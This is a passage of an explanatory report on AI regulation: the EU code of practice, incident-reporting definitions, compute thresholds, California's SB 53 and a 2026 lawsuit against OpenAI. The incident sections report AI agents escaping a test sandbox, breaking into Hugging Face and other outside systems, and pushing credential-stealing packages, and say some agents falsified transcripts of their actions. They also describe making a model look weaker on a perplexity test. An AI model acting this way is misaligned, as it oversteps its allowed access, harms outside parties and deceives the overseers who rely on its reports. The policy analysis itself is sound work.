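The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, in three groups led by Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. The other four handled transparency and copyright.

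Nearly 1,400 participants took part in the first round, according to Marcelin and Apraxine. The European Commission reported input from over 1,000 stakeholders in its press release on the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). An initial consultation brought in 427 submissions. The first draft followed on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft drew 354 sets of comments and the second drew 336. The third draft appeared in March 2025.

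The Act's deadline for the code was 2 May 2025, and the drafters missed it. By then the Commission was trying to simplify EU rules, and European companies were asking for a pause in applying the Act. The Commission refused the pause. It received the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began, and the AI Office and the Board published their assessment of it on 1 August.

### The dispute over access

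Model providers had their own meetings with the drafters. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the European Commission promised dedicated workshops for providers and for representatives of the member states. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the largest AI companies had privileged access, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings. Google, by contrast, complained that model developers were outnumbered.

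Both complaints can be true. Suppose 20 providers meet the drafters for two hours, and 400 other participants share a two-hour plenary. The providers are outnumbered twenty to one, but each gets six minutes, while each of the others gets 18 seconds.

There was a good reason to hold the workshops, since drafters have to ask the people who run a test whether it takes two days or two months. But the providers also had leverage that no other participants had, because the code is voluntary and would have failed if they had all refused to sign.

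Industry's main objection was that the drafts went beyond the Act. The first draft would have had signatories arrange independent testing before release, for example by the AI Office. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for such tests. The Act's Recital 114 mentions outside testing only as something a provider might do where appropriate. Civil society groups worried that the drafts did too little. The Ada Lovelace Institute said safeguards had been "considerably diluted" between the first and third drafts, though it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

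Complaints like these show what each side wanted, but showing influence requires a change in the text, and preferably a reason for it. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters noted what they had changed since the second draft and why.

According to one note, many participants, "in particular providers", objected that the second draft's assessments of whether a company was following its own safety framework would create too much paperwork. The drafters removed the assessments but restored them four months later in the final text. A signatory must review at least once a year whether it has departed from its framework, and explain any departure.

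Industry's argument about the limits of the Act had a more lasting effect. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The third required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or mitigating risk, a change the drafters said was "to better align with the AI Act". The final text kept that condition and requires companies to publish only summaries. Providers had made this general argument, but Commission lawyers could have raised it too.

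The drafters also clarified that the AI Office need not test models before release, after objections from "stakeholders" they did not identify. The final text has no explanatory notes, so the reasons for the last round of changes are harder to trace.

### The third draft beside the final text

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the final version of the chapter in *Safety & Security Chapter*. The table compares five of the final version's provisions with the March draft.

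| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to release a model | Risk assessment informs the decision | Provider proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | Stronger |
| Protection against theft | At least RAND's security level 3 | Provider sets its own goal, above a minimum | Mixed |
| Outside evaluators | Required unless a comparably safe model exists, from November 2025 | Same rule, without the delay | Mostly kept |
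| Updates to the model report | After a material change in risk | Also every six months for the most capable models | Stronger |
| Staff who report risks | Separate promise not to retaliate | One example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |

The final text mainly makes the rules on release decisions firmer. Under the March version, a provider that found a risk unacceptable already had to deal with it, for instance by adding safeguards or holding the model back. The final text allows a provider to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it also covers risks that are likely to become unacceptable soon. In both versions, the provider decides what is acceptable.

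The March draft's security requirements used a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that rates the protection of AI models from level 1 to level 5. Signatories would have had to reach at least level 3, and level 4 if they foresaw more capable attackers. The final text instead lets each company set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it wants to stop, but the goal must cover a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. RAND describes level 3 attackers almost identically, except that the budget is in dollars, so the final text kept much of the level 3 minimum without naming it.

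The drafters made more concessions elsewhere. They dropped the explicit commitment to level 4 and limited most of the security measures to protecting the model itself, whereas the March draft also covered training data, code and research insights. They also exempted any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. In return, a company must now adopt the security measures listed in the code or use alternatives that achieve the same objective. In the March draft, those measures were only illustrations.

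The final code kept the rule on outside evaluators, although in March 2025 the *Position Statement* (2025) from interface, a European think tank on technology policy, described compulsory outside assessment as "fiercely contested". A provider can still release a model without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators' job also became narrower, because the March draft referred to outside risk *assessments*, including tests of the model, while the final text requires only the tests. An outsider may therefore measure how good a model is at hacking without having any say on whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

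The clearest loss was in protection for staff. The March draft would have committed signatories not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. The July text lists non-retaliation only as the last of seven examples of what a healthy risk culture might look like. The drafters thought the legal protection of whistleblowers had gaps, and on the day of publication they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

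Signatories repeatedly promise to use "state-of-the-art" methods, and a change in the glossary's definition of that term affects who interprets the law. Under the March definition, a method qualified if a relevant industry consensus, or guidance from the AI Office, recognised it as at the forefront. A company could therefore have met the requirement by doing what its competitors agreed on. The final text calls that "best practice" and defines the state of the art as going beyond it. The drafters also removed a clause under which the AI Office could have ruled out methods by listing them as insufficient, so it is now less clear who decides which methods are at the forefront.

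### From "assess and mitigate" to a release decision

Most of the safety chapter covers the duty in Article 55 to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, such as those a model good at finding software flaws might pose.

The company first needs a safety framework, a document describing how it handles risk, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then identifies the risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to hack into hospitals.

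Next, the company tests the model, works out how the harm could unfold, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The company compares the results with the tiers in its framework, which it defines mainly by what the model can do.

Suppose the framework sets a tier at 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, and only vetted customers may use a model that reaches it. The new model solves 45. But outsiders with better tools have gotten the company's earlier models to solve about ten more tasks than its own staff did. The code requires a safety margin for this kind of error, so the company should treat the score as 55 and restrict access. A rival that had set its tier at 60 could release the same model to everyone.

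CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must define it in advance, so they can't freely adjust it just before a release. This is a useful constraint on each company, but it does little to make companies comparable with each other. The second draft required risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The drafters removed that requirement in March because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently.

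If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge for themselves. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. After release, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents.

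Much of this was familiar to the largest developers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three appeared before the first draft of the code and linked stronger safeguards to thresholds in a model's capabilities. Also in May 2024, companies at a summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

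The third draft is direct evidence that the drafters used this material, because it cites the Seoul commitments as a basis for a measure on disclosing whether governments or other outsiders have a say in release decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the draft drew largely on companies' existing practices. The code's measures and the frameworks of five companies cover similar enough ground that the Future of Life Institute (2025) could set them side by side in a table.

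This looks like Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, in which organisations' own practices become the law's meaning. Here, though, people without a financial stake in the companies chose which practices to adopt, and they added measures the companies had not generally promised, such as unredacted reports to a regulator and outside evaluators by default. They also had few other examples to copy. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls the code the world's "first major effort" to turn high-level AI safety principles into rules of this kind.

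The influence may now also run from the code to companies' frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories its framework tracks. Harmful manipulation stayed on the code's compulsory list in July, and in September Google DeepMind added it to its own framework. DeepMind had already been studying manipulation, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the code was the reason.

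The evidence is better for smaller developers that need a framework quickly. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a fill-in-the-blank sample framework that anyone may copy freely. It draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and also on a list of elements common to companies' policies. METR based an earlier version on the code's third draft, so the template was circulating before the code was final.

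### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The signatories by August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the most demanding one, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

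The code still affects companies that do not sign it. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggested that these providers could compare their own measures with the code's in a "gap analysis". If Meta does this, it will have to explain each difference to the AI Office. The code would then be close to a de facto requirement, which companies treat as compulsory although no statute requires it.

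The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. It gained its powers over new models on 2 August 2026, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its provider to restrict or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

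Early enforcement may be hard for outsiders to see, because the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before making any formal request. A company that changes its tests after such a dialogue doesn't have to say publicly why. The AI Office also needs skilled staff to question a company's tests. In July 2025 the drafters of the safety chapter called for 100 people in the office's safety unit, and said the Commission needed to recruit technical experts far more actively, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done.

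### How to read Commitment 8

The drafters also asked the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply with the code. On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which gives such guidance for a single commitment. Its research question is how Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, "should be interpreted".

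Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how a provider might manage systemic risk, though Article 55 doesn't mention a company's internal organisation. The drafters developed Commitment 8 from this example. Its Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities. A board committee or another suitable body oversees the risks. The executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or product development, monitors those risks. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the arrangement works.

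A signatory that sets up all four roles, as appropriate for its risks, counts as having fulfilled the measure. The March draft had offered an easier option, which let companies follow any one of several standards, including the relevant part of the NIST framework or of ISO 31000, an international risk management standard. The drafters had included it after participants asked which existing standards they could use, but they removed it from the final text. The Commission similarly refused to let JTC 21 adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17.

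The October report analyses Measure 8.1 as a lawyer would analyse a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose, then applying general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It adds best practices from other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist. Its abstract says the measure "requires" providers to define the four responsibilities, although the code is voluntary.

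A compliance officer now has four layers of text to consider: an article, a recital, a code and a report on the code. Only the article is binding, but the report may matter most in practice because it is the one with a checklist. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the code in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. It is unclear whether the report counts as such guidance, but its named author is the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and a cautious company would probably follow it.

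With a clearer measure, a company can find out what the AI Office is likely to look for, and journalists and staff can check the company against the same list. The risk, as in Edelman's employment cases, is that the structure alone is accepted as compliance. An AI company can appoint a chief risk officer, set up a board committee and complete the checklist within a few months. To find out whether the arrangement works, an official would have to ask when the risk officer last objected to a release and what happened next.

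## Incident definitions and compute thresholds in safety law

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office had its first major test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its tests. Nobody was hurt. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to tell any regulator.

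### A definition written for AI systems

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. A model is essentially a set of trained numbers, called weights, and a system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The Act originally covered only systems, and legislators added rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They required providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" but kept the definition they had already written for systems. According to DLA Piper (2025), that definition covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that causes one of four kinds of harm, even if it does so only indirectly.

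*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, tests the break-in against each of them.

| Kind of harm | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure in EU law |
| Infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights | Nothing serious enough on the public record |
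| Serious harm to property or the environment | No physical damage, and "property" seems to mean physical objects |

So on a literal reading, an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company's computers wasn't a serious incident. The causation requirement doesn't rule it out, because the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems counts indirect effects and treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened in that form without it. The entry on fundamental rights is the least certain. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and Hugging Face did not know at first whether the agents had taken customers' data, so a large leak could have changed the answer.

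The Commission had noticed the gap a year earlier, when it said in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that serious incidents also include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to the model or its physical infrastructure. The code of practice has the same rule, and gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report such a breach. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a breach "related to the model" can be an attack by the model, because the guidelines' examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. A company could otherwise object that the phrase covers only attacks on the model, such as the theft of its weights.

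This is a sensible reading, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. Since 1984 the Court of Justice has held that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and a provider facing a fine for not reporting would point out that the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity. The Commission would reply that the duty exists so that regulators learn about systemic risks as they appear. The Court accepted a similar argument from purpose in *SCHUFA*, though it was not reviewing a fine. IAB Europe and the credit agencies had read the GDPR narrowly to suit their own products, whereas here the regulator and outside experts widened a definition, and the literal text favours the companies.

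The Act's research exemption is another obstacle. According to MLex (2026), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but the exemption does not cover real-world testing. An escape is hard to classify because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run to gather data, and OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

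An internal model that OpenAI says it never intended to release was mainly responsible for the break-in, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act, and that a report must then cover every model that played a significant part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting. The guidelines on high-risk systems offer little help here because, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* points out, they assume that only one system contributes to an incident.

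OpenAI's conduct suggests that the uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the explanation. That is a guess about motives, but OpenAI did report another attack on outsiders under the same definition.

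### "Critical safety incident" in California

California regulates the largest developers through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a different safety bill, according to O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Since January 2026 developers have had 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

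1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

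The break-in was clearly a loss of control, but it injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near a billion dollars. Only the clause on deception arguably applies, because some of the agents falsified transcripts of their actions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That may overstate the exclusion, which covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. But OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out that no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

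A report under SB 53 would also have given the state little information. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the developer has to give only the date, a "short and plain" description of the incident, the reason the law covers it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. In the EU, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider must send details that include the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident.

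State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong and that he had worked with Governor Newsom to produce a bill the governor would sign. Since the break-in, an executive order has directed state officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report certain events whether or not anyone is harmed, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. An engineer can observe these events in the logs, whereas identifying "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a forecast.

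### What the Commission asked

The Commission first used its enforcement powers over model providers a few weeks after the summer's incidents, when it asked the main developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had something to explain, because it had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations.

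Both companies had voluntarily sent documents to the AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

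On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. It cites Bloomberg's sources, who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not need to show that a "serious incident" occurred, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks doesn't depend on that definition. It would still have to overcome the research exemption, and legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers internal research.

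### Operations as a stand-in for danger

Most of these duties apply only to the most capable models, and legislators needed a way to identify them that didn't rely on each developer's opinion. They chose the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶.

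A developer can estimate its total by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that, perform

10⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the European line and below the Californian one.

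The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is just below the compute used for the best models of 2023, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ is just above it. Neither marks a point at which models become dangerous. President Biden's October 2023 executive order introduced the 10²⁶ figure, requiring developers to report on larger training runs, and no publicly known model had crossed it at the time. Californian legislators used it in the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 and again in SB 53. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, and the Commission explained that this would capture the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

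The EU AI Act treats its compute threshold as evidence, while California's SB 53 treats its threshold as a definition. A model above the AI Act's threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider may argue that it doesn't, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Under SB 53, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. The four-fifths ratio has been used in both ways, first by American investigators as evidence of discrimination and later by computer scientists as a definition of it.

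This difference became important on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them could have put some models in the wrong category. The table shows which duties apply to three hypothetical models.

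| Training operations | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁴ | Documentation and copyright duties; more only if the Commission designates the model | Not a frontier model |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | Also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | The same duties as for 3 × 10²⁵ | Frontier model, with a public report at release and incident reports |

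If most of the 2026 Claude models took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic must give the EU AI Office evaluations and incident reports on them. In California, it could release one of them without the public report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model. If that model later escaped and injured someone, Anthropic would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

Some of the Californian duties apply to the company. A developer that has trained even one frontier model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. Kaplan wrote that *most* of the models were below the compute threshold, which suggests that at least one was above it, so Anthropic is presumably still covered. But the framework only has to address catastrophic risks from frontier models, which excludes highly capable models below the threshold.

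The compute count also needs interpretation. SB 53 adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a method in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. A base model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then received another 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would cross the 10²⁶ threshold. The Commission's guidelines also count operations spent on generating artificial training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention, so a developer that uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one could get different totals under the two. The developer's own engineers do this accounting, and no court has reviewed it. The Institute for Law & AI could not establish from public data whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was above or below 10²⁶.

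The thresholds also weaken as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, and would drop below the European threshold after about 15 months. The estimate is rough, but it shows why a number chosen in 2023 identifies a different set of models in 2026. The Commission can amend its threshold, and from 2027 a Californian department must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year. However, lower thresholds would also cover weak models whose developers used computing power inefficiently.

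One argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows the figure before training ends, and an inspector could check it against chip purchases and electricity use. No test of dangerous capabilities is as simple. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom complained that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. The bill he signed a year later kept the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

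### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

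Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word (or part of a word), the model gives every possible continuation a probability. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.8. This is the model's perplexity, which means that its average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

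Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it measures the result of training, while a compute threshold measures the computation used. If a developer finds a method that produces better predictions with a tenth of the operations, the model's perplexity improves even though its compute count falls. A rule based on perplexity could therefore cover the efficient models that SB 53 misses.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company near a limit would have a reason to do more of it. This is a familiar problem with legal metrics. Vendors of hiring software trained their models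 to reach a ratio of 0.8, and after that the ratio was less useful to outsiders for judging the models' quality.

Someone would also have to choose the test text, and a model may predict news articles well and computer code badly. A developer could make the score less reliable by training the model on the test text, or deliberately raise the model's perplexity on that text to make it appear weaker. If the companies choose the text, they control the test. Perplexity would determine only when a company has to show adequate safeguards, and there is no agreement yet on which safeguards are adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic were both commenting on a rule that would restrict them and their rivals.

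### When a company's promises become its duties

Under SB 53, adequacy depends mostly on what developers do. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" and national and international standards. The developer must then comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Since there are few official standards for preventing AI catastrophes, much of the law's content has to come from industry consensus, and the best evidence of that consensus is what the largest companies have published. The judges Edelman studied came to accept employers' practices over several decades, but here the legislature referred to the industry's practices from the start. The code of practice for general-purpose models instead defines the state of the art as going beyond industry consensus.

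A practice can also stop being the consensus without any vote by legislators if enough companies drop it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. A company can change its own framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

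An early dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group said that OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI, which had written the framework and was the first to interpret it, answered that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently over long periods. It said this model could not, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

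SB 53 still improves on voluntary promises. Before 2026, California could already sue a developer for misleading the public about its safeguards, but no state law required the developer to have a safety framework or follow one. Now a large developer has to do both, and to publish and explain any change to the framework. But a company that promises to test each model for six weeks can be fined for stopping after five, while it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing." Lawyers will notice this, so frameworks may become vaguer.

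### Late courts, private evidence and irreversible errors

Courts corrected the credit agencies' reading of Article 22 because a woman who was refused a loan sued. Violations of safety rules seldom leave someone with a similar reason to sue. If a model escapes its test environment without doing harm, nobody outside the company has been wronged or knows that it happened. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on model providers. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but a less expert victim might never have traced it to an AI company.

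Developers also hold most of the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed such escapes, though KQED notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and others may have had some without disclosing them. In November several civil society groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Without that ability, even a precise threshold depends on companies reporting their numbers honestly.

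A late correction is also less useful when the harm is permanent. After *SCHUFA*, a lender can reconsider a refused applicant. But SB 53 does not make a loss of control reportable until it has injured or killed someone, so the first such incident to clarify the rule would already have done so. If regulators define incidents too broadly, companies waste staff time on unnecessary reports, and a small office may overlook the important ones. If they define them too narrowly, other developers may not learn of a flaw they share until it has caused serious harm. For the largest risks, a definition that is too narrow is clearly worse, which is a reason to read "serious" broadly when the text allows it.

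Developers can reply that they know most about how their models fail and that fixed statutory tests quickly go out of date. Recent events support both points. The compute thresholds lost much of their meaning within three years, and a detailed list of forbidden test scores from 2023 would have been useless by 2026. The EU's definition of a serious incident was out of date before it applied to models, and SB 53's drafters did not anticipate an attack by agents in which nobody was injured. OpenAI also disclosed the break-in although its duty to do so was doubtful.

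Developers can often design tests and explain the results better than outsiders could, which is a good reason to let them do so. But their knowledge is a poor reason to let them decide which failures a regulator hears about, because they could use it to choose what to leave out. The Institute for Law & AI's proposal for California would not leave that decision entirely to developers. The law would list observable events that developers must always report, and the state could add to the list without new legislation. Developers would also report anything else they consider important for public safety.

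### *California v. OpenAI*

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company over a lack of "adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Florida had sued it in June for releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. The California case appears to be the first in which a court may have to decide what safeguards a developer owes the public while it is still testing a model.

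The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants civil penalties and an order stopping such tests.

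The judge may not need a general definition of adequate safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. On those claims, the court can compare what the company promised with what it did. This would be easier than defining adequate safeguards, but it would leave a developer that had promised nothing in a safer position than one that had made promises.

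The nuisance claim goes further because it doesn't depend on a promise. In California a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, so the judge would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. OpenAI's spokesperson suggested one answer by telling reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If a court accepts that as a defence, the industry's common practice becomes the legal standard.

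American judges have rejected that argument before. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must ultimately say what is required. That case concerned the duties of ship owners, though, and radios were cheap and known to work. OpenAI could argue that nobody yet has an equally reliable way to contain its most capable models, but California would probably answer that a company without one shouldn't run the test.

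The case may also end in a settlement, as many suits by attorneys general do. A settlement would leave "adequate" undefined in law, but it could include a court order listing specific safeguards, such as constant monitoring or a test environment with no route to the internet. Other developers' lawyers could then work from that list.

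## Ways to keep technical readings answerable to the law

A settlement in the California case could give other developers a list of safeguards to copy, but only OpenAI and the attorney general's lawyers would have a say in it. Reformers have proposed more public ways to decide what a vague rule requires. Some proposals would change how rules are drafted, and others would let courts and regulators correct a bad reading sooner. The main AI safety bills before Congress would require outside evaluators to test the most advanced models.

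### Lawyers and engineers drafting together

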